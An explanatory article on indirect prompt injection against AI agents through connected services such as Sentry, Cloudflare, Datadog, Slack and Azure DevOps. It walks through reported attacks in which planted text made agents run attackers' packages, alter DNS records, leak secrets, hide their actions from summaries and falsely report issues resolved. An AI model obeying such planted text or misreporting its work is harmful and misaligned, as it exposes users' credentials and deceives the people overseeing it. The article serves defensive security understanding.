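# How attackers use connected systems to reach an AI agent and run code

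## What are an agent's connected systems, and how can one lead to code execution?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, works in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. Programmers use agents to find and fix bugs, and companies use them to sort mail, answer customers and track projects. An agent's connected systems are the services it needs access to for this work, such as the chat service Slack, the code-hosting site GitHub, the error monitor Sentry, an email account, or the service that builds and publishes a company's software.

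Other people can also write to those systems. Strangers file bug reports on public projects, customers send email, and error monitors record whatever text a failing program was handling. An attacker who knows that an agent will read this material can include instructions meant for the agent, hoping it will run a program on the user's machine that the attacker could not have started from outside. This is code execution, which means that commands or programs chosen by the attacker run on a machine the agent can use.

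### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The software around the model first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model receives the prompt as tokens, which are numbers standing for pieces of text, and generates more tokens. These form either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. One message from the user can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

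The model only produces text. The surrounding software turns some of that text into actions, so the model never touches a file or a network directly. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, calls this software the harness. The model works only from its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. In Claude Code, this window holds the conversation, file contents, command output and the system's instructions. Text that enters early in a task is still there many tool calls later, unless the harness has condensed the conversation into a summary.

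The harness runs with the user's permissions. Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from the command line, including build tools, package managers and scripts. Users can restrict this with a setting that makes the agent ask before each file edit or command. Another setting, the default for terminal sessions in recent versions, leaves most actions to a classifier that automatically blocks risky ones without asking the user.

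The agent also needs a connector to reach an outside service. The connector defines the tools that the service offers, such as searching issues, posting a comment or fetching an error record. Developers used to write a new connector for every data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented an open standard, MCP, to replace these separate connectors. Under MCP, a service offers its tools through an MCP server, which may run on the user's machine or remotely, and the agent's application (the host) opens a separate client for each server. The maintainers' notice for the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits. Downloads are a poor count of users, but the notice also gives more concrete signs of adoption. The design company Figma and the database provider Supabase run MCP servers,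 and agents make nearly a fifth of all monthly interactive queries at the monitoring company Honeycomb.

Under the architecture of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), no server should read the whole conversation or see into another server. The host, however, gathers text from all of them into one context. A bug tracker's server cannot call the email server's tools, but text from the bug tracker reaches a model that can. The Model Context Protocol specification also requires hosts to get the user's consent before any tool call, but acknowledges that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. An agent's own restrictions don't always cover its connectors either. Codex runs its shell tool, which passes commands to the operating system, inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. Bolin writes that tools from MCP servers fall outside that sandbox and have to supply their own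 safeguards.

### One harmless request

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent on her laptop to summarise the open bugs and fix the first. The harness sends the model her request and the list of tools. The model requests a call to the issue tracker, and the connector makes it, using the access she granted when she set it up. The connector returns the titles, descriptions and comments of every open bug, and the harness appends them to the prompt. This is the first time outside text enters the prompt, and if the project is public, strangers may have written it.

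The model then starts on the first bug. It may retrieve the full discussion, an attached log or the matching record in the error monitor, and each retrieval brings in more text from elsewhere. It then runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, edits them and runs the tests again, much as Anthropic describes for a request to fix failing tests. All these commands run on her laptop with her permissions. At the end she gets a summary and a repaired program.

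The agent has taken direction from strangers at almost every step here, even though nothing has gone wrong. Good bug reports give steps that reproduce the fault, name the file to look at and often propose a fix. An agent that ignored all of these directions could not do the job, so a rule against following anything in a tool response is of little use to the programmer. The agent has to use the report while recognising when a sentence in it serves somebody else's request instead of hers.

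### Indirect prompt injection

Attackers exploit that difficulty through indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else. The programmer Simon Willison coined the older term, prompt injection, in September 2022, by analogy with a well-known attack on databases. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the attacker at that stage was the person typing into the chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described attacks in which the user is the victim, observing that once an application fetches documents for a model, anyone who can write such a document can send the model instructions remotely.

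Greshake and colleagues tested planted text on Microsoft's Bing Chat, the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot and a mock assistant of their own, which could search, read and send email, consult an address book and keep notes. The text influenced all three. The mock assistant read a poisoned email and passed it on to the user's contacts. Instructions hidden in a code comment could influence Copilot's suggestions, but the effect was considerably weaker inside larger programs. The researchers compared processing untrusted text to executing arbitrary code. In 2023 this was mostly an analogy, with the text as the program and the model as the computer, because none of the mock assistant's tools could run a command. Coding agents do have such a tool, so for them the comparison is close to literal.

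Developers cannot simply tell a language model which text is an instruction and which is data, as they can with a database. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the text can never become a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models allow no such fix. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that operation distinguishes instructions from data.

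Developers label each stretch of the prompt with a role, such as system, user or tool, and train models to give some roles more weight than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how closely a model's internal representation of a passage's role matches its label. They wrapped identical passages in different role labels and trained small classifiers, or probes, to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. When they gave one model text that sounded like a user but was labelled as tool output, the probe assigned it an 88 per cent probability of being user text and 9 per cent of being tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the probe found the least confusion to 70 per cent where it found the most. These tests require access to a model's internals, so the evidence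 comes from openly released models and may not apply in detail to the strongest commercial ones.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) makes a theoretical argument to the same effect. Current models convert both instructions and data into points in one mathematical space, and the paper proves that such a design cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection unless something enforces a separation. The proof rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often attacks succeed or what a barrier outside the model could achieve. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even with a working separation, false data can do harm without containing any instructions. For example, if a bug report names the wrong software package as the missing one, an agent may install it while following only its user's instructions.

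### The four links

An attack that ends in code execution has to pass through four links, and each has its own conditions.

1. The attacker writes into a connected system. This takes some place where the attacker can put text or a file and where the agent will later look. On a public issue tracker anyone can do so, while other systems require membership or a stolen account.
2. The agent reads the text. A tool call has to return it, and it has to arrive in the context without a filter removing it or a length limit cutting it off. The attacker does not need to see the user's prompt or even know the task, as Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, note in setting out what such an attacker controls.
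3. The model acts on the text. It has to request a tool call that it would not otherwise have requested. Models vary from run to run, so a text that fails once may work later. Brodt and colleagues add that if the planted instruction asks for something the model would do under ordinary conditions, the attacker has no safety training to overcome. For a coding agent, running a command is entirely ordinary.
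4. The action runs code. The agent needs a tool that executes programs, or a way to change a file that some other program will execute. Its permissions have to allow the step, and so does any person or filter whose approval it needs.

A break at any link stops the attack. If each link has a probability, given that the links before it held, then the chance of the whole is the product of the four:

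P(attack) = P(write) × P(read) × P(act) × P(run)

Most experiments fix some of these terms at 1, which affects how their results should be read. Ye and colleagues, for instance, gave an agent a shell and a file of secrets and asked it to summarise a web page with a hidden instruction to upload the file. The page always reached the model and the tool was always available, so they were measuring the third link almost alone. With a plain injection, most of the models, all from 2025, complied in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts. But a single poisoned page or bug report can reach every agent that fetches it. If fifty agents read it independently and each has a 2 per cent chance of complying, the chance that at least one complies is about 64 per cent. The true figure could be a good deal lower, because copies of the same model tend to resist or comply together, or it could be higher, because an attacker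 can reword the text and try again.

### What the attacker gains

An attacker who wants to run a program on a company's machine usually needs a flaw in exposed software, a stolen password or an employee willing to open an attachment. An AI agent gives the attacker another way in, because it already has access to local files, stored credentials and internal services, and it accepts text from outside as part of its job. Computer scientists have long called this kind of program a confused deputy, meaning one with authority that someone without authority tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assess the damage as if they had given the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

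A flaw in GitHub Copilot's agent mode, catalogued in 2025 as CVE-2025-53773, shows all four links in a commercial product. According to Kashyap and colleagues, instructions in a source file or an issue led the agent to run a command the attacker had chosen, bypassing the confirmation step that should have stopped it. Planted text doesn't have to read like a command. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people.

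Many attacks on agents do serious harm without running code. An assistant that can read a mailbox and send messages can forward confidential mail to a stranger, and one with access to a calendar can delete appointments. In these cases the tool call itself does the harm, so the attacker needs only the first three links, and an agent with no shell is still exposed. Code execution requires more of the attacker but also lets them do more. Unlike a tool that only sends email, a program can do anything the agent's account on that machine permits, and it can keep running after the agent has finished.

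The categories overlap in practice because attackers often run code to steal data. In Ye and colleagues' test, the agent uploaded a file of secrets, which is theft. But the agent also had a shell, which can run other commands just as easily.

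## What does one attack look like from start to finish?

In June 2026 Tenet Security, an Israeli company that sells protection for AI agents, published an attack it called agentjacking, in which a false error report leads a coding agent to run a stranger's program. According to Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), the attack needs only the error monitor Sentry, the connector through which agents read it, and a developer who asks an agent to fix some bugs. Tenet launched publicly within days of the research (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so it had a commercial reason to make the danger look large, but anyone can check much of the mechanism against the way Sentry works.

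### A key that anyone can copy

Companies add a small piece of Sentry's code to their websites and apps. When something fails in a visitor's browser, that code sends Sentry a record of the error message, the functions that were running and some details of what the visitor had been doing. Sentry sorts these records into issues on a dashboard for the company's programmers to work through.

Each error report has to reach the right company's project, so the page's code includes a Data Source Name (DSN), an address that contains a key. The visitor's browser needs the key to send the report, so anyone who opens the page's source can copy it. Sentry documents the DSN as safe to publish because it only lets someone submit errors, not read the project's existing ones. As long as only people read the dashboard, a stranger with the key can do little worse than fill it with junk reports.

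Once an agent reads the same records, an attacker can use the key to get write access, the first of the four links, with almost no effort. The attacker copies the DSN from a company's website and submits one fake error. *Agentjacking* (2026), an analysis on a programmer's blog, explains that the sender controls the whole record and that Sentry processes it exactly as it would a real crash.

### From the error record to the command line

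The second step requires that someone at the company has connected an agent to Sentry and that a developer asks it to look at recent errors. The attacker can't make this happen, but such requests are routine, and the false record looks like any other unresolved issue. The agent calls the connector, an MCP server that Sentry provides, and receives the false record in the tool response.

The third link is getting the agent to act on the record, which Tenet did by copying the look of Sentry's own advice. The researchers wrote Markdown, a notation in which ordinary characters mark headings, tables and code, into the error message and the names of some data fields. The connector passed it through, and the response then appeared to contain a section of Sentry's guidance, with a proposed resolution and a diagnostic program to run. The Hacker News (2026) describes the result as visually identical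 to Sentry's template. The model receives only text, and an attacker can type the same characters that Sentry's software generates for a heading. Role labels don't distinguish the real guidance from the imitation, because both reach the model as tool output.

Tenet also added a warning to ignore untrusted data to the agents' standing instructions, but the agents still ran the program. Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, told TechSpective (2026) that an agent in the middle of an investigation treats the fix as its own conclusion, so it never applies the warning about outside data. This interpretation fits what the researchers saw, but they did not measure it directly.

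The fourth link was the agent's existing ability to run programs. The Sentry connector only delivered the text. The agent then used its own command line to download a package from npm, the public library of JavaScript code, and run it. Like the agent, the package had the developer's permissions, so it could read cloud keys, Git credentials and the addresses of private code repositories. Tenet's test package checked which credentials it could reach and reported back, but a criminal's package could have copied them.

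Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* lists Tenet's advice to block outgoing network connections by default, which Tenet says is enough to stop both the download and the data leak. This is a long-established kind of security control, yet Tenet had earlier called the attack "invisible to every security control" because the developer or the company has authorised every action in it. Blocking connections may be inconvenient for developers who install packages every day, but it would have broken this chain even if the company never recognised the report as false.

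### What the figures count

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with public DSNs that an outsider could use to submit errors. According to *Agentjacking*, 71 of them have sites in a standard ranking of the top million. The total counts only organisations exposed to the first step of the attack. An organisation on the list may have no agent connected to Sentry, or one that can't run commands, and in either case the attacker gains nothing.

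Over 100 agents acted on the false errors in what Tenet describes as controlled testing. Tenet reports successful runs at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers, and Hackread's *Agentjacking* adds that the technique worked on Windows, on macOS and in automated cloud pipelines. All four links worked in each of these runs, which makes them much stronger evidence than a count of exposed keys.

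Propelex's *Every Step Was Authorized* (2026), a post by another security vendor, describes the organisations as consenting, but Tenet's summary does not mention consent. This matters because volunteers may set up their systems differently for a test. Nutrient, a document-software company, reports in *Emerging threats* that it received a forged Sentry issue meant to get an engineer or an AI agent to run a package posing as a Sentry diagnostic tool. Nutrient describes the package as a credential stealer. It isn't clear whether the issue came from Tenet's testing or from a real attacker.

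The third figure, an 85 per cent success rate, is the hardest to interpret. The headline of *Agentjacking* applies it to Claude Code alone, but the article applies it to Claude Code, Cursor and Codex together. Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* also names all three, so the combined figure has better support. Neither article identifies the models or gives a separate rate for each agent, so the attack may have succeeded far less often against one agent than against the others.

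Tenet's summary doesn't give the number of attempts behind the percentage either. The Hacker News reports that Tenet tested the attack against over 100 organisations, while Tenet counts over 100 agents that ran the program. Both can be true if each organisation counts once and Tenet made at least 118 attempts, because 85 per cent of 118 is about 100. It is also unclear what counted as a failure. The test package reported back only when it ran, so unless Tenet could watch the agents, it couldn't distinguish one that read the false report and ignored it from one that never read it.

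The 85 per cent therefore makes most sense as a rate for agents that Tenet knew had read the report. In the earlier formula, it would be an estimate of P(act) × P(run), with P(read) left unmeasured. The number of successful attacks also depends on P(read). If one in ten of the exposed organisations had a suitable agent that read the false report, the expected number of successful attacks would be 2,388 × 0.1 × 0.85, or about 200. The one in ten is invented for illustration, and nobody has published the real share.

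Propelex attributes the failed attacks to agents that stopped to ask for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command. If that is right, the models accepted the false advice almost every time, and only the approval step at the fourth link stopped any attacks. Tenet's summary gives no reason for the failures, so Propelex is the only source for this explanation.

### What Sentry and the others could change

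Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the root cause, calling it "technically not defensible". It instead turned on a filter that blocks one string from Tenet's test. Propelex adds that Sentry left the fix to the companies that make the models. All of this comes from Tenet's side. *Agentjacking*, published in mid-June, noted that Sentry had made no statement of its own.

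Sentry's answer is convincing about the point where it receives errors. A website that reports its own crashes has to give every visitor's browser a key for sending reports, so that key can't be secret. Requiring a digital signature would not help, because the browser would need the signing key too. Filtering by content is also difficult, because real error records contain code, file paths, text that users typed and sometimes a suggested fix. Blocking one string stops only that wording, and a filter strict enough to stop false advice would also remove some true advice.

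But Sentry also makes the connector, where it has more options. The connector could strip the formatting from submitted fields, so that a stranger's text could no longer pass for one of Sentry's headings. It could also return Sentry's guidance separately from the submitted data and mark records that arrived through a public key as unverified. These changes would not make a model immune, because Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage can override its label, and a plain sentence recommending a package would still reach the agent. However, Tenet relied heavily on imitating Sentry's formatting, and repeating the test without it would show how much the formatting contributed to the 85 per cent.

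The agent's maker has the most influence over the last two links. It can train the model to be more suspicious, make the harness require approval before installing a package, or run commands where they can't reach the developer's credentials. It is less able to judge whether a package belongs in a particular company's software. Sternberg told TechSpective that this takes knowledge of the business that no model company has. An approval prompt leaves the decision to the developer, who has more of that knowledge but may trust a command that seems to come from Sentry.

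Sternberg compares the situation to the early years of cloud computing, before providers and customers had agreed who was responsible for securing what. Sentry can't see what an agent does with an error record, and Anthropic can't see whether the error really happened. Even if Sentry is right that it can't keep forged errors out, it may still be able to deliver them to agents in a safer form.

### Blocked requests and false alerts

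On 9 August 2026, Tenet presented a wider set of attacks, called ghostjacking, at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas. The researchers covered Sentry again and added two other services companies use to monitor their systems: Cloudflare, which carries web traffic and blocks suspicious requests, and Datadog, which collects logs and alerts.

Tenet didn't need a key for the Cloudflare attack. When Cloudflare's firewall blocks a request, it keeps a record that includes text the sender wrote. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* explains that the researchers sent a request that the firewall would block, with text made to look like the result of a security scan. A user then asked an agent to review the blocked requests. The agent read the planted text and, to fix the supposed fault, changed the company's entries in the domain name system (DNS),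 the directory that browsers and mail servers use to find a company's machines. The change could send visitors and email to the attacker's domain. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent also reported the issue as resolved.

Tenet says the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. SC Media specifies that Claude Code was running Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since released newer models. If Tenet ran only ten trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly 100. The researchers also had one AI session refine an attack against another, using each refusal to find wording the target would accept. If they used wording refined this way in the trials, the result applies to an attacker who has prepared carefully for this model.

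The attacker's code never ran in the Cloudflare case, so the attack needed only the first three links, along with an agent that could read the logs through one connector and change settings through another. *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), from the advisory firm IANS, recommends not letting agents that read logs change anything. An agent with that restriction could still have treated the false scan result as real, but it could only have passed the result on to the analyst.

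The Datadog attack did end in code execution. Datadog, like Sentry, issues keys for use in websites, and Tenet found more than 2,700 of them in public. The researchers used such a key to plant a false alert that called for an urgent diagnostic check. When an engineer asked Claude Code to look for errors, the agent ran the attacker's command, which sent out cloud credentials and other secrets. Read-only access to Datadog would not have prevented this, because the agent ran the command with its own tools. SC Media and SecurityWeek report no success rate for the demonstration, but it is still good evidence that agentjacking doesn't depend on a peculiarity of Sentry's product.

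Estimates of how many companies are exposed vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine reported that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That figure seems to come from market share, since 42 per cent of those companies use Cloudflare and 48 per cent use Datadog. Using either service does not mean that an agent reads its logs and can act on them. SC Media reports at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, six of them confirmed Fortune 500 companies. Tenet may have missed some, but this count is based on the combination of access that the attack requires.

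### A false fix from Sentry's own AI

Tenet's new attack on Sentry reached the coding agent through a second AI. Sentry's own agent, Seer, analyses errors and suggests fixes, and a coding agent such as Cursor can receive Seer's analysis through the Sentry connector. In the case SC Media describes, Seer read the false report and presented the attacker's fix as its own finding. Cursor accepted the finding and ran the malicious package.

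This relay hides where the advice came from. In the first attack, Tenet imitated Sentry's guidance, and a connector that removed the formatting could have exposed the imitation. Here Sentry's own product, Seer, wrote the guidance, so a connector that marked submitted fields as unverified might still leave Seer's answer unmarked. Seer may also reword the fix, which would get it past a filter that looks for a known string.

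The first agent doesn't need any dangerous tools for this attack to work. A company could reasonably rate it as low risk because it only reads errors and writes summaries, and can't run commands. The risk comes from the second agent, which can run commands and treats the summaries as reliable. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately would miss the connection between them.

On the other hand, the attacker now has to get past two models. The third link splits in two:

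P(act) = P(Seer adopts the fix) × P(coding agent follows Seer)

If an agent already follows the raw report 85 per cent of the time, the relay through Seer can do better only if the chance that Seer adopts the false fix and the chance that the agent follows Seer's advice are both above 85 per cent. The relay is more useful against an agent that seldom follows raw reports. For example, if a coding agent follows advice in raw error records 20 per cent of the time but follows Seer's advice 80 per cent of the time, and Seer adopts the false fix half the time, the relay succeeds 40 per cent of the time, twice the direct rate. These numbers are only an illustration, as SC Media and SecurityWeek give no rate for either step. A fair test would send the same false fix to the same coding agent with and without Seer in between.

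Tenet says the three companies believe they cannot prevent the overall attack pattern at their end. This is harder to accept for Seer than for the public key, because Sentry builds Seer and decides what it reads and passes on. Sentry could stop Seer from repeating commands that appear only in submitted text, or attach a warning to any conclusion that depends on such text. Developers would lose some good suggestions, because real error messages sometimes contain the right command.

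## How does an attacker get to write into a connected system?

Tenet got its text into Sentry and Cloudflare without breaking into either service. Other connected systems are harder to write to, and an attacker with more access can do more than add text. Access falls into roughly five levels, from easiest to hardest to get.

| Level of access | What the attacker has to do first | What the attacker gains |
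|---|---|---|
| A system open to anyone | Send an email or file a public issue | Content only, under a stranger's name |
| Ordinary membership | Belong to a chat workspace or a project | Content under a name that colleagues trust |
| A stolen account or access token | Take over a login or copy a token | Content under someone else's name, and the power to alter old records |
| Control of a connector or its supplier | Get a change into the supplier's product | The power to change tool descriptions and every response, and often to ship code |
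| A connector that was malicious from the start | Persuade someone to install it | The same powers, used whenever the attacker chooses |

The order is approximate. For instance, publishing a malicious connector takes little effort, but getting a particular company to install it may take a lot. An employee with a grudge is already at the second level.

### Access without a break-in

Anyone who knows a person's phone number can write to an agent that reads that person's messages. Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, tested this in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) with the coding agent Cursor and a connector that could read and send WhatsApp messages. The researchers sent the user a message, which appeared in the tool response when the agent listed recent chats. The agent then leaked the user's contacts through WhatsApp, but it ran no code for the attacker. The researchers had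 to make the message resemble part of the connector's own output, much as Tenet imitated Sentry's headings.

Public code projects are just as open, because a stranger with a free GitHub account can usually write issues, pull request descriptions and comments on them. Microsoft found that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the agent inside a project's build pipeline, could expose the pipeline's secrets when it processed any of these.

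At this level the attacker can submit text, but only as an unknown sender, and can't edit anyone else's records. A company could therefore have its agent ignore text from unknown senders. That would have stopped the WhatsApp message, but on a public project it would also discard many useful bug reports.

An attacker who is a member of the project can get past a filter of that kind. On 21 July 2026 Manifold Security published a finding about Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code, planning work and running releases. *Invisible Ink* (2026), an account by the security vendor Secure.com, explains how the attack works. A contributor to one project opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code with a written description. The contributor can hide instructions in comments in the description, which the web page doesn't display but Microsoft's MCP server returns in full.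 When a reviewer asks an agent to check the change, the agent receives the hidden instructions, while the reviewer sees an ordinary description.

In Manifold's demonstration, the agent started a release pipeline in another project, opened a confidential wiki page and pasted its contents into a comment on the attacker's pull request. The hidden text also included an instruction to leave these actions out of the agent's summary. The attacker had no rights in the other project, but the reviewer did, and the attack worked because the MCP server uses the credentials of whoever is running the agent. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) also describes the attack as a use of the developer's permissions. Manifold got it to work on both Copilot CLI and Claude Code, though Secure.com's account gives no success rate for either.

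The pipeline run comes close to code execution. The attacker made a company's machines run a release that nobody had asked for, which could do real damage. But the pipeline presumably ran the other project's own code, so the attacker chose only when it ran.

Microsoft had already added a defence called spotlighting to this MCP server. Spotlighting puts markers around untrusted text to help the model tell data from instructions. It covered pipeline output and wiki pages, but not pull request descriptions, which any contributor can write. When Secure.com published its account on 22 July, Microsoft had acknowledged Manifold's report but had not released a fix.

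Neither the stranger on WhatsApp nor the contributor on Azure DevOps broke into anything. In the Azure DevOps case, the contributor opened a pull request, and the agent used permissions its user really had. A company that waits for signs of a breach in Azure DevOps may therefore miss the attack. Membership is often easy to get, since many companies give contractors, suppliers and guests accounts in their chat workspaces and projects.

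### Stolen accounts

An attacker who takes over an employee's account can write as that employee. Colleagues' agents then receive the text under a familiar name, and a filter that accepts text only from members lets it through.

In *007* (2026), the cloud security company Mitiga connected Claude Code to Slack and tested whether the agent would treat an employee's message as an instruction. It did, and forwarded a link from the message to the researchers' manager. The test didn't involve a stolen account, but a thief with access to the employee's account could have sent the same message. Mitiga reports only one such exchange, so the test shows that the agent can make this mistake but not how often it does.

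Mitiga's main experiment ran in the opposite direction, from the agent into Slack. Mitiga wrote a malicious skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. It looked like a guide to product work, but it required the agent to send out a link to finish the job. The researchers asked Claude Code to research whether a company was worth buying. The agent did the research and sent the link to five colleagues under the user's name. The attack depended on the user either approving the agent's actions without reading them or having turned approval off.

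The attacker in this experiment posted on Slack under a trusted name without learning a password. Access to one agent can therefore give an attacker write access to a system that other agents read. Mitiga warns that the method could spread from agent to agent like a worm, but the experiment ended with messages to people and did not involve a second agent.

A stolen account can also let an attacker change old records. Suppose a company's wiki has a two-year-old page on setting up the test environment, and programmers' agents consult it whenever they start on a new machine. An attacker who changes one line of that page doesn't have to get anyone to look at a new message, because the page already has readers, and its age makes it look reliable. Ordinary members can often edit shared pages too, but only under their own names, while someone with a stolen account can make the edit as the person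 who maintains the page. With an administrator's account, the attacker may be able to change almost anything. Many wikis keep a history that would show the edit, but an agent won't see it if its connector returns only the current text.

Reconstructing such an attack may be difficult. Mitiga points out that Slack provides audit logs only to customers on Enterprise plans, and that these logs leave out message content. A company can see from them that an agent sent something through the connector, but it needs the agent's own logs to find out what.

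### Access tokens

Attackers often don't need a password, because connectors don't use one. When a user connects an agent to Slack or GitHub, the service issues an access token, which the connector sends with every request. Depending on the permissions the user granted, called scopes, a token might let a program read public channels, post messages or change code. Most services accept a token from whoever presents it, so a thief who copies one can do everything it permits. The thief also avoids any second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, because the user completed that step when granting access.

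How long a token lasts depends on the service. Under OAuth, the standard most services use to grant this kind of access, an access token often expires after an hour or so. But the program usually also holds a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens for weeks or months, or until someone cancels it. Slack's tokens don't expire by default, and GitHub lets users create personal tokens that never expire. A thief who copies one of these may still have access long after the employee who created it has forgotten about it.

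Some credentials are publicly exposed. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) reported that attackers had used ARTEX, an agent framework for offensive security work, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. Such a secret identifies a program rather than a person, and anyone who holds it can act as that program. The attackers' agents then used the compromised applications to take further actions inside the victims' organisations. Because agents did the searching, attackers may soon find a secret that a programmer publishes by mistake.

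Stealing tokens from a vendor does more damage than stealing them from a single user. A company that sells an add-on for Salesforce, the widely used customer database, needs a token from every customer that installs it. Each token gives access to only one customer's data, but the vendor stores them all, so a thief who gets into that store can reach every customer. Even excellent security on the customer's side makes no difference, because the requests come with valid tokens from a product the customer has approved.

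In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. They searched that data for cloud keys and other credentials. Google's threat researchers, who investigated the thefts, counted more than 700 organisations that might have lost data. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the thefts began.

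In the Drift theft, attackers used tokens stolen from an AI vendor to access its customers' data directly, so no model had to read planted text or act on it. But some tokens allow writing as well as reading. A thief with many such tokens could plant text in hundreds of companies' records, under the name of a product they all trust, and wait for their agents to read it.

### A trusted supplier's update

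An attacker who controls a connector can invent, omit or reword records without changing those in the original system, because the agent sees only what the connector returns. Anyone who checks the original system will find nothing wrong.

The connector also supplies the tool descriptions, which explain what each tool does and when to use it. The model receives these descriptions even if it never calls the tool. A post by Microsoft's incident-response team (Microsoft, 2026) gives an example. A finance team adds an outside company's MCP server to its agent to check suppliers' bank details. A developer later pushes an update that keeps the tool's name and summary but hides new instructions in its description. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gives a normal answer, but it also collects the last thirty unpaid invoices and includes a summary of them in its request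 to the server.

This example is an illustration, not a report of one incident. Microsoft says it has seen such techniques used in 2026 against a growing range of company agents, but names no victims. In the example, only data leaves the company, but an attacker could use the same kind of description to tell an agent with command-line access to run a command.

An attacker who controls a supplier can also ship code to its users, as the Amazon Q case showed in July 2025. Amazon Q is a coding agent, not a connector, but its Visual Studio Code extension also reaches users through updates from a supplier they trust. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported that an outsider had added instructions telling the agent to wipe users' computers, and that Amazon had included them in a public release. The person responsible claimed to be exposing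 the company's "security theater".

SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports an outsider's claim that they submitted a pull request to the extension's public code repository on 13 July and received administrator credentials. Version 1.84.0, with the planted instructions, came out on 17 July. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the problem to a GitHub token with too many permissions in the settings of its build service. Both accounts could be true if the pull request gave the outsider a way to get that token. The outsider would then have gone from proposing a change to a public project, which anyone can do, to controlling an official product in four days.

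The added code ran when the extension started, but a syntax error stopped it from calling Amazon Q's command-line agent, so the instructions never reached the agent. This account comes from the official vulnerability entry, reproduced in *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The entry's medium severity rating is fair for what the code did but is a poor measure of the access behind it, since a more careful attacker could have shipped code that worked. SC Media reports more than 964,000 installations, but that figure counts every installation since the extension's launch, not the users who received version 1.84.0.

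The outsider didn't need the agent, because code in an extension already runs on the user's machine and could have deleted files itself. An attacker who can ship code skips to the last of the four links, so the model's resistance to planted text no longer matters. An attacker may still want to use an agent, because a paragraph of English can look less suspicious to a reviewer or a malware scanner than a program that deletes files.

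Security specialists have dealt with compromised suppliers for much longer than with agents. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches the risks of language models to older kinds of software weakness. It classes prompt injection with confused-deputy attacks, and compromised plugins with software supply-chain attacks. A common defence against supply-chain attacks is to check that a download matches the publisher's copy. That check would not have helped Amazon Q's users, because the publisher's copy contained the planted instructions.

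### A connector that changes after approval

Some connectors are malicious from the start. Invariant Labs built one for its first WhatsApp experiment, published in April 2025. The connector, an MCP server, offered a single tool that returned a random fact, and the tool's description said so. The user approved it. The second time the server started, it replaced the description with one containing instructions for how the agent should use the separate, trusted WhatsApp connector. The agent followed them and sent the user's chat history to the attacker. The user still had to confirm the outgoing message, but the confirmation prompt did not make the theft obvious.

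The attack worked without the agent ever calling the malicious tool. The agent only needed to have both connectors attached, because their tool descriptions share one context. Sandboxing the malicious server would not have helped, since the server only supplied text. As in the test with a message from outside, the attacker got data but not code execution. Invariant Labs gives no success rate for either test.

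The two experiments also allow a rough comparison between controlling a connector and only sending a message. The researchers found the message harder to get right, because their wording for the tool description failed there and had to be adapted. They suggest that models may give tool descriptions more weight than tool responses, partly because of their training, and that descriptions are more prominent in the context. They didn't test this explanation, and one pair of experiments on 2025 models is too little evidence to settle it. If it is right, an attacker who controls a connector has a better chance at the third link as well as more ways to use the first.

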